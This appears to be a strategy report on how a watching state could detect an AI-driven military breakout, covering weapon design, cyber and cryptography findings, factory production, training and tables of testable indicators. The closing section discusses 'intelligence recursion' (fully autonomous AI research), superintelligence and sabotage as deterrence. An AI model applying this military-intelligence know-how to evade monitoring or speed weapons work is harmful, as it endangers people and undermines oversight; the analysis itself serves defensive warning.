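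Weapons designers were already relying on simulation before current AI models existed. WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) describes the Pentagon's move from paper designs to computer models. AI makes the simulations much faster. Generous and colleagues cite a weather model that runs 45,000 times as fast as traditional methods, a gain that faster chips alone would not have delivered until 2045. They treat weather as representative of the complicated physics in weapons. But such a model learns from past cases, and there are fewest of these for truly new weapons.

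Prototypes depend on materials. According to Generous and colleagues, AI has identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, a number that would have taken about 160 years to find at the old rate of 2,500 a year. But someone still has to make a promising compound in useful amounts and test whether it cracks when hot.

Tests need a range, clear airspace, measuring equipment and people who can stop the flight if it goes wrong. The US Air Force is developing drones to fly alongside its fighters, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) describes one firing a missile over the Mojave Desert in a phased series of tests. A competing drone had also fired one in July, and another validation event was due in December. Nuclear weapons take even longer, and Generous and colleagues say that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

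These slow steps limit how much time AI can save. In the earlier illustrative example, conversion took 36 months at the traditional pace. Suppose, again for illustration, that setting the requirement, designing and simulating take 20 of those months, and building and testing take the other 16. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, it takes two months and the whole stage takes 18, half the original time. To reach the 12 months assumed in the fast case, the rival would also have to cut building and testing to 10 months. It could do this by flying more prototypes at once and accepting more crashes, which would also give satellites more to photograph.

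### What states have demonstrated and what they have announced

The clearest public demonstration comes from NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads. It used AI, two supercomputers and 3D printing to develop a proof-of-concept test vehicle called Aires Tide. In May 2026 its scientists dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over an army range in Utah, and both flights succeeded. NNSA said the project was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. It did not describe the project used for comparison or separate the effect of AI from that of 3D printing, so the sevenfold figure does not measure AI's contribution. Approving a weapon for service would also take much more than two successful drops.

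Most public evidence on China concerns AI inside weapons, which reveals little about whether AI helps design them. In February 2025 the state arms company Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. The Decoder reports that several Chinese army procurement documents name DeepSeek. According to IBTimes UK, Xi'an Technological University claimed that its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours, but Reuters could not confirm the claim. These three reports count as one source, because they all relay the same Reuters review of papers, patents and procurement records.

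There is less evidence of Chinese engineers using AI to design weapons. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *AI is massively increasing China's new weapon development speed* describes ChatBearing, an AI agent for designing rolling bearings. Researchers at Chongqing University presented it in a defence engineering journal. Engines and gearboxes need bearings, and saving a few days on each of many such parts could shorten a whole programme. The aircraft engineer Wang Yongqing has said that DeepSeek is helping to develop new combat aircraft by taking over routine work, according to hi-tech.ua's *China is developing combat aircraft using DeepSeek artificial intelligence*, but his claim has no measured result behind it.

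Chinese researchers also publish work on AI for guiding missiles. China Aerospace Studies Institute (2026), part of the US Air Force's university, describes a paper from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics on a neural network that quickly works out how a hypersonic glider should evade interceptors. Another system is meant to distinguish American stealth fighters from decoy flares in infrared images. Researchers tested it in the laboratory and in simulation, according to OECD's *China Develops AI for Missile Targeting of Stealth Aircraft* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database. Neither result shows that the system works in flight.

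In November 2025 Generous and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, AI had not led to a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. The public record of weapons engineering since then gives no reason to disagree, because Aires Tide is a proof of concept and nobody has publicly reported a similar Chinese flight test. They also warned that a lack of announcements is not reassuring, because any country would keep such a breakthrough secret. The best reasons to doubt their finding a year later come from software.

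### A century of undersea research in ten years

Pruet and colleagues use a hypothetical to show how faster military research could affect existing plans. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would be where it would otherwise have been in 2130. The US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and depend on being hard to find. Undersea sensing would already be fifty years ahead of what the navy could have expected at the end of the submarines' service.

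Pruet and colleagues assume the tenfold figure rather than predict it. They think AI might help find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors more practical, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. They also quote the AI researchers Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI could slow science down if it makes good predictions from wrong theories and so keeps those theories in use. Jason Pruet co-wrote both this paper and the Los Alamos one, so agreement between them should not count as independent support.

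Even if research became ten times as fast, a new sensor would have to survive in salt water and detect real submarines among the noise of ships and whales. A navy would then have to build many of them and deploy them at sea. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists a "transparent ocean" among the superweapons that AI might make possible, and describes superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, as a way to speed up all later military innovation. Superintelligence may produce ideas faster, but sea trials would set much of the pace for a new physical sensor, and foreign navies could watch some of those trials.

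The same advantage could also come from a better way of analysing data from sensors already in the water. A rival could develop this method in a data centre and install it at its existing listening stations. This version of the breakout would take the software route, and an analyst who listed only new ships and sensors would miss it. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will make significant discoveries possible in a data centre with almost nothing for outsiders to observe. If it does, they expect some traditional warning signs to become less useful and new ones to emerge.

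### Cyber operations, where the design is nearly the weapon

In cyber operations, a finished design is almost a finished weapon, because the weapon is a program and building a prototype mostly means writing the code. Designers can test it on a copy of the software the target uses, which is much closer to the real thing than a simulated drone is to a real one. They need no special materials or test range.

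The remaining work is mostly gaining access. The attacker has to get into a particular network, learn how its owners have set it up, and stay unnoticed until the attack. The defenders may also repair the flaw at any time, which would make the tool useless. A state can't store such tools for twenty years as it can missiles, so it has a reason to keep finding new ones. A steady supply of flaws and working attacks would therefore be a better sign of a breakout than any single tool.

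Claude Mythos Preview shows how suddenly this supply could improve. Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026 because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice.

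Epoch AI found the clearest gain in exploiting flaws, which corresponds to conversion because it means turning a known weakness into a working attack. An analyst extending the earlier trend would have expected this level of ability in about November 2026. A seven-month error would use up most of the illustrative software route, which took 10 months. Foreign governments learned of the jump in April because Anthropic announced it.

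### Cryptography findings that the laboratories withheld

In December 2026 the public learned that American laboratories had kept back findings with obvious military value. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they had been discussing the matter privately with the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

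On 2 December three American agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The same day the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, urged the operators of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks to switch sooner to encryption that should withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind the affected systems while testing unreleased models. The companies restricted access to the findings and published neither their methods nor the exact dates of discovery.

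The government called the threat "significant", according to *US govt and AI companies just sounded the alarm on security systems* (Simons, 2026), but the three agencies also said it was not immediate and widespread. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Accounts of what the government asked the companies to do also conflict. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA wanted the two companies to stop this work, apart from a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause but could not establish whether every company had complied. By 8 December the NSA was disputing such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett,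 2026). A foreign analyst would have had even less chance than these well-connected American reporters of finding out whether the research had stopped.

These findings are the closest known case to the breakthrough that Generous and colleagues had in mind, and they had named codebreaking as a problem well suited to AI. Their conclusion still holds on the public evidence, because the discoverers were American companies that told their own government, and the new encryption standards do not share the weaknesses. The conclusion would look much weaker if a Chinese laboratory had made the discoveries first and kept them secret. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, and according to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. Messages that a rival has already intercepted and stored would also remain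 at risk after networks switched to the new standards.

### Sudden silence as an indicator

The cryptography case weakens the argument that analysts should watch for research fields that go quiet. While Anthropic was withholding these weaknesses, it published papers on lattice cryptography that it says are unrelated. An analyst who counted the company's cryptography papers would have seen an active field. According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported that the unpublished findings, not those papers, had prompted the NSA's warning.

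Analysts can also notice silence only if someone was publishing before. Pruet and colleagues recall that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it private for years until it appeared in the open literature. Because GCHQ had never published the work, there was no drop in publications to notice.

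As Brandwein objected, a gap in the journals still does not show what the other side is building. If the Nanjing researchers stopped writing about hypersonic gliders, they might be designing a new glider or a defence against American ones, or they might have lost their funding.

False alarms would be common too. If 2 per cent of 200 research fields went quiet each year for ordinary reasons (illustrative figures), four would look suspicious. AI could weaken the sign further, because a handful of people with many AI agents could do secret work that once needed dozens of published scientists. A state could also have a model write plausible papers under the names of researchers who had moved to secret projects.

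A halt in publishing is more useful for deciding where to look. If the Nanjing researchers stopped publishing and a missile range then became busier, the combination would deserve attention because few innocent causes would explain both. Some tests remain visible even in sensitive fields. For example, Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) mentions a finalization test of a Chinese hypersonic anti-ship missile, which its analysts had already covered in January.

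A sudden hurry to replace old encryption would have been a better clue than silence in the cryptography case. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the change to their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. A state that secretly found such a weakness would have to replace its own encryption quickly, which others might notice, or risk having its messages read by anyone else who found the weakness. But a hurry can also have an innocent cause, since American national security systems already faced a deadline of 1 January for moving to the new standards, as Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

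### Testable indicators

Chinese engineers publishing full test results for AI-designed weapon parts would be a reassuring sign to add to the list, because a state hiding a breakthrough would have little reason to allow publication.

| Indicator | Innocent explanation | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months, at least two of five named weapons design institutes order computers that can run a frontier model offline, and their tenders require a connection to design simulators | Ordinary modernisation | Whether the same institutes also book more time at test ranges |
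| At a named range, a changed prototype flies within 30 days of a failed test three times in a row, when the usual gap was at least 90 days | Engineers had spare prototypes ready, or made only small software changes | Whether the shape, engine or sensors changed between flights |
| At least six of ten named researchers in one weapons field publish nothing for 12 months, while activity at the range that tests such weapons rises by half | A new secrecy rule, while the range is busy with an older programme | Whether researchers in neighbouring fields also stop publishing |
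| Survey ships tow or lower unfamiliar equipment near the rival's own submarines on at least five occasions in six months | Ocean science, or routine testing of how quiet the submarines are | Whether the ships return to the same area with changed equipment |
| Three times in 90 days, the rival's military networks receive protection against a software flaw before the software's maker has announced it | The maker gave early notice | Whether the maker knew of the flaw at the time |
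| The rival orders its ministries to replace a widely used type of encryption within 12 months, after previously allowing at least five years | A reaction to foreign warnings or to progress in quantum computing | Whether the order came before any public warning |

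## Factory retooling, training and deployment

Engineers can build a few prototypes by hand, but fielding thousands of weapons takes factories, suppliers and trained units, all of which are harder to hide than a design bureau. But China was expanding its arms industry before today's AI models existed, so a watching state has to pick out an unusual change from a large build-up that has ordinary causes.

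### What changes when a weapon goes into production

A manufacturer moving from prototypes to series production first has to settle the design, because every later change means altering tools and parts. It then buys machines, signs up suppliers, hires workers and often puts up a building. Most of these steps leave a public trace.

| What changes | Where an outsider might see it | What usually stays hidden |
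|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Satellite images, construction notices | What workers make inside |
| Machine tools | Tenders, and customs data if the tools are imported | Purchases from domestic makers |
| Suppliers of motors, batteries and castings | Accounts of listed companies | Private companies, and who the final buyer is |
| Explosives and propellants | Satellite images of blast walls and widely spaced buildings | Explosives taken from old weapons |
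| Electronics | Trade data, chip makers' accounts | Parts that civilian products also use |
| Labour | Job advertisements, fuller car parks | Transfers within a company |
| Power | New substations, heat in infrared images | A plant that already had power to spare |

Explosives and propellant production is the hardest to disguise, because builders put thick walls or earth banks around the work in case of accidents. Arms Control Wonk's *Always Be Casting*, a guest post on an arms control blog, used visible construction to estimate Iran's missile output. Workers pour the propellant for a solid-fuel motor into its casing in a pit and leave it to harden, which takes longer than any other step, so the number of pits limits how many missiles a country can make. Builders install the pits' large concrete chutes before putting up the surrounding building. The post counted the chutes in images taken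 during construction and estimated that Iran had 44 to 56 pits. If 50 pits each produced two motors a month (illustrative figures), Iran could make at most 100 a month, and fewer if some pits stood idle.

Sam Lair and Michael Duitsman of the Foreign Policy Research Institute did a similar analysis of a Saudi missile plant, according to *Saudi expanding missile factory to build long-range, more powerful missiles* (2026). They identified a new building with casting pits, flanked by what look like blast walls, in images from April 2025 to September 2026. They think Saudi Arabia is preparing to make larger missiles.

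A plant that assembles small electric drones has no casting pits and may look like any other workshop from above. But armed drones need explosives, and 100,000 drones carrying one kilogram each (an illustrative figure) would need 100 tonnes. Analysts may therefore have a better chance of noticing a drone programme at the plant that fills the warheads than at the one that assembles the drones.

### The build-up already under way in China

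CNN's *‘A new arms race’*, from November 2025, shows how much open sources can reveal about Chinese missile plants. Reporters compared public information on China's two main state missile contractors and their subsidiaries with satellite images. One government notice mentioned a construction project in Shaanxi province belonging to the main contractor for solid-fuel rockets, and other notices gave the project's size and rough location. CNN used these notices to find the site, where builders had already started on blast walls. CNN then measured how much floor space each site had added every year since 2020.

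China expanded 65 of 99 sites linked to missile manufacturing and 22 of 37 bases of the Rocket Force, which operates its land-based missiles. The sites gained more than 21 million square feet (about 2 million square metres) of floor space between early 2020 and late 2025. The pace of expansion at the production sites nearly doubled in the two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

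These figures fit ordinary rearmament at least as well as an AI military breakout. The growth began five years before DeepSeek released R1 and sped up after a war that showed how many missiles a modern campaign uses. The experts CNN interviewed linked it to a possible attack on Taiwan. Other countries are also expanding their missile plants for reasons unrelated to AI. For instance, IISS's *Russia is expanding its solid-propellant motor-production facilities* describes substantial work at five Russian sites. Growth of this kind probably has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

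CNN also had no comparison group, such as civilian aerospace plants over the same years, and it measured floor space rather than output. Some of the new buildings may hold offices or stand half empty. The study is most useful as a baseline, because a later surge would have to stand out from growth that was already fast.

Chinese aircraft plants have grown too. J. Michael Dahm, a former naval officer at the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, found more than eight million square feet of new manufacturing space. In *What Satellite Imagery Can Tell Us About China’s Military Build Up* (2026), he estimated that China would be able to build 300 modern fighters a year from 2027. He accepted that some of this capacity might go unused, but doubted that output would be below 250.

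Dahm's two examples from the city of Shenyang show that satellites detect new construction better than retooling. About ten miles north of the existing fighter plant, an image from mid-2023 showed farmland and two villages. By February 2026 the site had a runway and about four million square feet of unfinished factory space. A new plant on that scale gives years of notice. At the old plant, he could not tell whether the company would go on making older fighters, close the lines or retool them for the newer J-35. Retooling mostly happens indoors, so a rival in a hurry could avoid attention by converting a factory it already has.

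Company accounts can help here because they record sales, which overhead images of factory roofs do not show. Bloomberg examined nearly 400 listed Chinese companies and found about 80 with direct ties to the missile supply chain, making products from infrared sensors to stealth coatings. Asia Times reports that nearly 40 per cent of these suppliers had record revenue in 2025, and that their combined sales rose 20 per cent to 189 billion yuan (about $28 billion). Revenue at China's 300 largest listed companies fell overall, so general economic growth does not explain the rise.

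A rebound might explain part of the 2025 rise. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish institute that tracks arms sales, found that revenue at China's largest arms companies fell 10 per cent in 2024 as corruption allegations led to the delay or cancellation of major contracts. Orders postponed from 2024 would inflate the figures for 2025. If the two studies had covered the same companies, a 10 per cent fall and a 20 per cent rise would have left sales only 8 per cent higher after two years.

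Revenue can fall while factories get busier. Two IISS researchers found that four of China's seven big state arms groups had lost revenue, although defence spending had risen 32 per cent in real terms over five years. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026), they blamed purges of managers and price cuts forced by the army. Analysts should prefer counts of parts shipped to financial figures when those counts are available.

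### How long it takes to reach quantity

Ukraine is the best-documented recent case of a weapon going from small numbers to millions. In March 2023 the government started a pilot scheme for buying drones and electronic-warfare equipment, according to Interfax-Ukraine. That December President Zelensky set a target of one million drones for 2024. Ukrainian companies exceeded the target with first-person-view (FPV) drones alone, making more than 1.5 million, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones made up over 96% of UAVs military used in 2024* (2024). Pilots steer FPV drones using the drone's camera.

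The table below combines figures from Interfax-Ukraine, Georgetown Security Studies Review and *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Polish research centre OSW. The categories differ from year to year, so the table gives only a rough idea of the growth.

| Year | New aerospace companies | Drones made | Electronic-warfare sets made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 41 | A few thousand FPV drones | 53 |
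| 2023 | 132 | 600,000 small drones | 98 |
| 2024 | 183 | About 2.2 million | 34,400 |
| 2025 | 107 by late April | More than 4.5 million expected | 385,800 forecast |

Ukraine therefore reached millions of drones a year within 21 months of starting the scheme. Hubina's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025) reports that the armed forces were due to receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025, almost two and a half times as many as in 2024. The government planned to make more than seven million drones of all kinds in 2026, according to Online.UA's *Ukraine plans to produce over 7 million drones in 2026*.

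OSW describes many small producers working in makeshift home workshops, partly because Russia bombs factories. An analyst with only satellite images would have missed much of this production. Company registrations were a better sign, since they more than tripled in 2023, before output reached the millions.

Trade data were of limited help because Ukraine had no separate customs category for drones until 2023 and most Chinese drones and parts arrived through other countries. Polish drone exports to Ukraine, for example, rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. The data were still good enough to check a claim by President Zelensky, who said in May 2025 that China had stopped deliveries. OSW found no support for this in Ukrainian or European customs figures.

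China would leave fewer traces of this kind, because it makes most of the parts itself. It produced 98 per cent of the lightest drones that Ukraine imported in 2024, and about 90 per cent of the optical fibre available for drones that trail a cable. If China started a crash programme, trade data might show its exports of motors and batteries falling as its own factories used more of them.

Large numbers of drones did not by themselves give Ukraine a decisive advantage. OSW estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target, largely because of armour and jamming. The drone forces were using more than 250 models, and rules the government introduced in December 2024 to impose common standards also slowed purchases. In June 2025, according to Janes, Zelensky said Ukraine could make about eight million unmanned systems a year but could not afford to.

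The last column of the table is encouraging for a watching state. Output of electronic-warfare sets rose about 350-fold in 2024, so simple countermeasures can also be produced in large numbers within a year. But many of these sets were small jammers for use in a backpack or a trench, and a new air-defence missile would take much longer.

The contest over fibre-optic drones was less encouraging. These trail a thin cable, so nobody can jam them. Ukraine had early models in 2023 but dropped the idea to concentrate on AI guidance. Russia brought its own to the front in summer 2024 and was using them in large numbers by early 2025, which helped it push Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine didn't deliver its first ones until April 2025, even though it already knew the technology and could see the Russian drones in use.

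### Replicator, a missed target

The United States tried something similar in peacetime. On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman 2026) is an insiders' account of it. Hicks approved the first systems just before Christmas 2023. Choosing them normally takes one to two years, but officials did the steps in parallel and finished in under four months. Deliveries began in late spring 2024, about nine months after the announcement.

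The programme then fell behind. A former official said that when he left in June 2025, forces had received hundreds of systems and the Pentagon had thousands more on contract. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also says that forces had fielded hundreds by that summer. Hicks and Sherman left government in January 2025 believing that the programme was on track, and write that they cannot say whether it met the August deadline.

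The Wall Street Journal blamed software failures, unreliable hardware and slow manufacturing, according to WJBC. Hicks and Sherman do not explain any shortfall, because they have had only public information since leaving. They do describe late budgets as an obstacle. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. A Chinese programme could also face delays, since corruption cases have already held up Chinese arms contracts.

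Replicator mostly used existing designs, such as the Switchblade 600 attack drone, so the two years cover production and fielding but hardly any design work. It was still fast by American standards, as the Pentagon's most expensive programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to Army Times (2026).

Replicator also shows what a foreign analyst can learn from a public programme. Chinese state television ran a segment on it within days, so Beijing knew the aim and the deadline early. The Pentagon kept most of the systems and numbers secret, and did not name any system until about five months after it approved the first group. A Chinese analyst who believed the announcement would have expected thousands of drones by August 2025 and warned of a force that did not yet exist.

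Chinese industry may be faster. *China Can Now Build 5,000 Satellites a Year as Space Ambitions Grow* (2026) reports that researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that China's commercial space companies can now make more than 5,000 satellites a year, up from a few hundred three years ago. That figure is capacity, not output, and the companies had an obvious commercial reason to expand. Still, it suggests that Chinese factories could raise production of a complicated product more than tenfold in three years of peacetime.

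### New units, doctrine and forward stocks

Fielding a weapon takes more than building and storing it. The Congressional Research Service lists some of the questions that were still open for Replicator: how many people thousands of drones would require, how to train those people, and whether the armed services should create special drone branches.

In Ukraine these changes began before mass production. Brigades formed the first drone assault companies at the start of 2023, when the country had made only thousands of FPV drones. A separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, followed in June 2024. In February 2025 the Drone Line project brought together five of the best units to develop a new way of fighting in which drones attack anything that moves within 10 to 15 kilometres of the front. An analyst who noticed the first companies would have seen the change more than a year before one who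 waited for the new branch.

However, modernising armies often create new units. In April 2024 China broke up its Strategic Support Force and created separate forces for space, cyberspace and information, a change that can be explained without an AI military breakout. A better sign would be a change in who does a particular job, such as a training manual that gives drone companies a task that artillery used to perform. Such changes are harder to make because established branches usually resist losing work. OSW reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief initially blocked the drone forces.

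Missile stocks also need a baseline. In December 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China's Rocket Force had increased its missile supply by 50 per cent in four years, according to CNN. That is about 11 per cent a year, so another year of growth at that rate would be normal for China, even if it worried Taiwan. Where the missiles go can be more informative than how many there are, because ammunition is ready for use on the coast but not deep inland.

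Even then the purpose may be unclear. Dahm describes a network of roads, tunnels and about 50 launch pads that China has built beside a base for DF-26 missiles, which can reach the American territory of Guam. Specialists disagree about whether it is a training ground where crews practise hiding and firing, or a place to move missiles around in a war so that an enemy can't find them. StratNews Global's *Satellite Images Show Launch Pads Near China’s Nuclear Infrastructure* describes more than 80 pads near China's missile silos that could serve either mobile missiles or air defences. A pad is evidence that a state wants the option of using it, but the state could leave it empty for years.

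### Exercises

Satellites now detect movements quickly, but working out what a movement means takes longer. On Woody Island, a Chinese base in the South China Sea, one image showed an empty parking area, and another taken about three hours later showed two bombers.

In late October 2025 Dahm was checking which fighters China kept at Hotan, an air base in the far west. He found the J-16 brigade he expected, along with 12 J-20 stealth fighters, four bombers and about a dozen support aircraft. He then looked at neighbouring airfields and counted almost 200 aircraft at eight bases, spread across more than 1,200 nautical miles. There was no news of trouble on the border with India. Dahm concluded that he was probably looking at Red Sword, the Chinese air force's annual exercise, and that it was the largest in several years.

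Later events support him. By mid-November most of the aircraft had apparently moved to a training base in the Gobi Desert, where they operated for a little over two weeks. But an analyst looking at the images in October did not have that evidence. As with Able Archer, the clearest sign that forces are only exercising may be that the exercise ends.

The mix of aircraft interested Dahm more than the total. A Chinese fighter brigade normally has 24 to 36 aircraft, but in photographs of one base he saw small groups of three different types of fighter with a high-altitude drone. The pilots may have been practising against unfamiliar opponents, or learning to combine old and new aircraft in one force. Learning to combine them would be a sign of new doctrine, but the photographs fit both explanations.

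A state can hide a deployment by calling it an exercise and not sending the units home afterward. In February 2022, Russian troops who had come to Belarus for an announced exercise invaded Ukraine from there. More subtly, a state can send the troops home but leave their ammunition and fuel behind, which shortens the next deployment. Holding the same exercise every year also makes foreign analysts less likely to react when one is a real deployment.

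A state can also imitate a deployment to frighten or distract its neighbours. Dahm thinks China wants outsiders to focus on its one- or two-day drills near Taiwan, which an air force can fly without repairing any aircraft. A five-week exercise tests repairs and supplies, so an exercise's length is better evidence of preparation than the number of aircraft involved. He also wonders whether China meant satellites to photograph two secret fighters that it left outdoors at a remote test base in August and September 2025. Analysts should give less weight to anything a rival could easily have hidden.

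Some training takes place out of sight. In December 2025 the American commander in the Pacific said his forces were exercising with Replicator systems in "secure spaces", according to Hicks and Sherman. Chinese analysts who watched only airfields would presumably have missed these exercises.

### What AI could change

No public study appears to have measured how much AI shortens either stage, but the cases above suggest which signs would remain visible. A flexible factory, with general-purpose machines and robots, could switch from car parts to drone frames mainly by loading new instructions. AI could write those instructions, plan the production line and inspect the parts. The plant would need fewer new machines and workers, and perhaps no new building, so most of the signs in the first table would weaken.

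AI would change the chemistry of munitions production less, because propellant still has to harden and 100,000 warheads still need explosives. It might have fixed some of Replicator's software sooner, but it would not have ended the budget delay in Congress. As factories become more flexible, a watching state should pay more attention to explosives and bulk materials and less to construction and hiring.

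A rival could hide much of the training by using simulators, in which AI can play the enemy and adjust to each trainee. Operators also have less to learn if their drones find their own targets, and few operators may be needed. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that about a dozen, with enough drones, could hold several kilometres of front that once needed dozens of soldiers in trenches. Crews would still have to practise loading, launching and repairing real drones. A rival could skip some of this practice, but it would risk discovering faults in battle.

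A software update produces few of these signs because forces can install it at their home bases. The remaining signs are testing beforehand, operator briefings and perhaps a short pause in flying.

Updates can only do what the existing hardware supports. Ukrainian engineers have been developing software that lets a drone track its target without a radio link for the last few hundred metres, which makes jamming useless at that point. In late 2025 OSW judged that the software was not ready for wide use, partly because the video from the drones' cameras was too poor. A rival planning a breakout by update might therefore buy drones with better cameras and processors than their current software needs. That purchase could be visible a year or more before the update. An attack through computer networks would not provide even that warning, because it needs no new equipment at the front.

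### Testable indicators

The lists could include reassuring signs, such as steady civilian orders at a suspect plant, or units that leave an exercise on time and take their ammunition with them. The numbers in these tables are illustrative. The first table covers factory retooling.

| Indicator | Innocent explanation | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of ten named car-parts plants stop civilian deliveries within six months, while their electricity use stays within 10 per cent of normal | They lost a customer and are preparing a new civilian product | Whether an arms company or military buyer takes the output |
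| Plants that fill warheads or cast propellant add 30 per cent more filling buildings or casting pits within 12 months | Ordinary rearmament, or replacement of unsafe buildings | Whether the new equipment fits a weapon already in service |
| China's exports of small electric motors fall by 40 per cent for two quarters, while the makers' output stays level | Export controls, or higher civilian demand at home | Whether civilian drone makers in China also run short |
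| A plant orders enough tools to make 10,000 weapons a year within 90 days of the weapon's first test flight | A simple design that needs little testing | Whether suppliers of explosives and batteries receive orders of matching size |
| At least 20 of 80 named missile suppliers ship twice as many parts in a year as their average for the previous three | Delayed contracts from earlier years | Whether shipments stay high for a second year |

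Several of these indicators could share an innocent cause, such as a new five-year plan that funds every arms company at once. The second table covers training and deployment.

| Indicator | Innocent explanation | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| At least five brigades form units with the same new drone specialty within 12 months, and a military school opens a course for it | The army is copying Ukraine | Whether the school trains more operators than the current drones need |
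| A new training manual gives drone units a task that artillery or aircraft performed before | An experiment, or rivalry between branches | Whether the older branch loses people or ammunition |
| At least a quarter of the units in an annual exercise are still at forward bases 30 days after its usual end | Bad weather, or a longer exercise | Whether live ammunition and field hospitals arrive |
| Three named coastal depots receive twice their usual number of ammunition deliveries for 90 days | Replacement of old stock | Whether old ammunition leaves at the same rate |
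| Most drones of one type stop flying for at least five days, then return with changed radio signals at every base | A safety fault, or a routine update | Whether a test range tried new tactics with the same type beforehand |
| The armed forces buy 10,000 drones with processors at least four times as powerful as their current software needs | Cheap parts, or planning for a long service life | Whether a weapons institute is testing new software on the same model |

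## Which stage gives the earliest reliable signal

Signs of a breakout become more convincing with each stage but leave less time to act. A state that cannot watch every laboratory, test range and factory equally closely has to choose where to put most of its collectors. Serious arguments support starting at the beginning, middle or end of the sequence. Most of them come from writing on deterrence, arms control or economic competition, so applying them to warning is partly an inference.

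### Models and computing power

The best argument for watching the first two stages is that the later ones may come too fast. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, worry less about any particular superweapon than about a rival that can develop and field new ones faster than everyone else. They think a rival would most plausibly get that advantage through "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research. They would make recursion a red line, and crossing it could justify sabotage. Anthropic calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI, which is a reason to watch chips as well.

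How well this works depends on how long recursion takes. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections of the time from recursion to superintelligence range from months to years. They report that David Abecassis thinks recursion could take only days to weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Even months may be too short. If recursion took nine months and the watching state had the illustrative 12-month response lag, its response would come three months after superintelligence existed. That response could help only if the rival still needed time to build weapons.

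Outsiders would also find recursion hard to distinguish from the heavy use of AI in research that *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) already describes at leading companies. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger. For example, the share of code that AI writes is easy to define but a poor guide to the speed of research.

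In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis calls such red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* disputes the common assumption that great powers will see a rival approaching the critical threshold. Chips are easier to count, but AI Frontiers describes how China could stockpile them for a national cloud service and Washington could mistake this for a surge towards superintelligence.

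### Conversion into weapon designs

The argument for the middle of the sequence starts from the idea that AI is not a weapon by itself. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compare AI to the internal combustion engine, which transformed the weapons that used it. If they are right, a powerful model does little military harm until engineers put it into a drone, a missile or a hacking tool, so conversion is the first distinctly military step. Commercial competition can explain a better model or an automated laboratory, but not easily a redesigned prototype flying over a missile range a month after the last one crashed.

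The OpenAI paper by Pruet and colleagues supports tracking conversion separately in each field. In its hypothetical example, a tenfold speed-up in undersea sensing would upset plans for submarines even if research on tanks or fighters went no faster. An index of general AI ability would not show such differences between fields.

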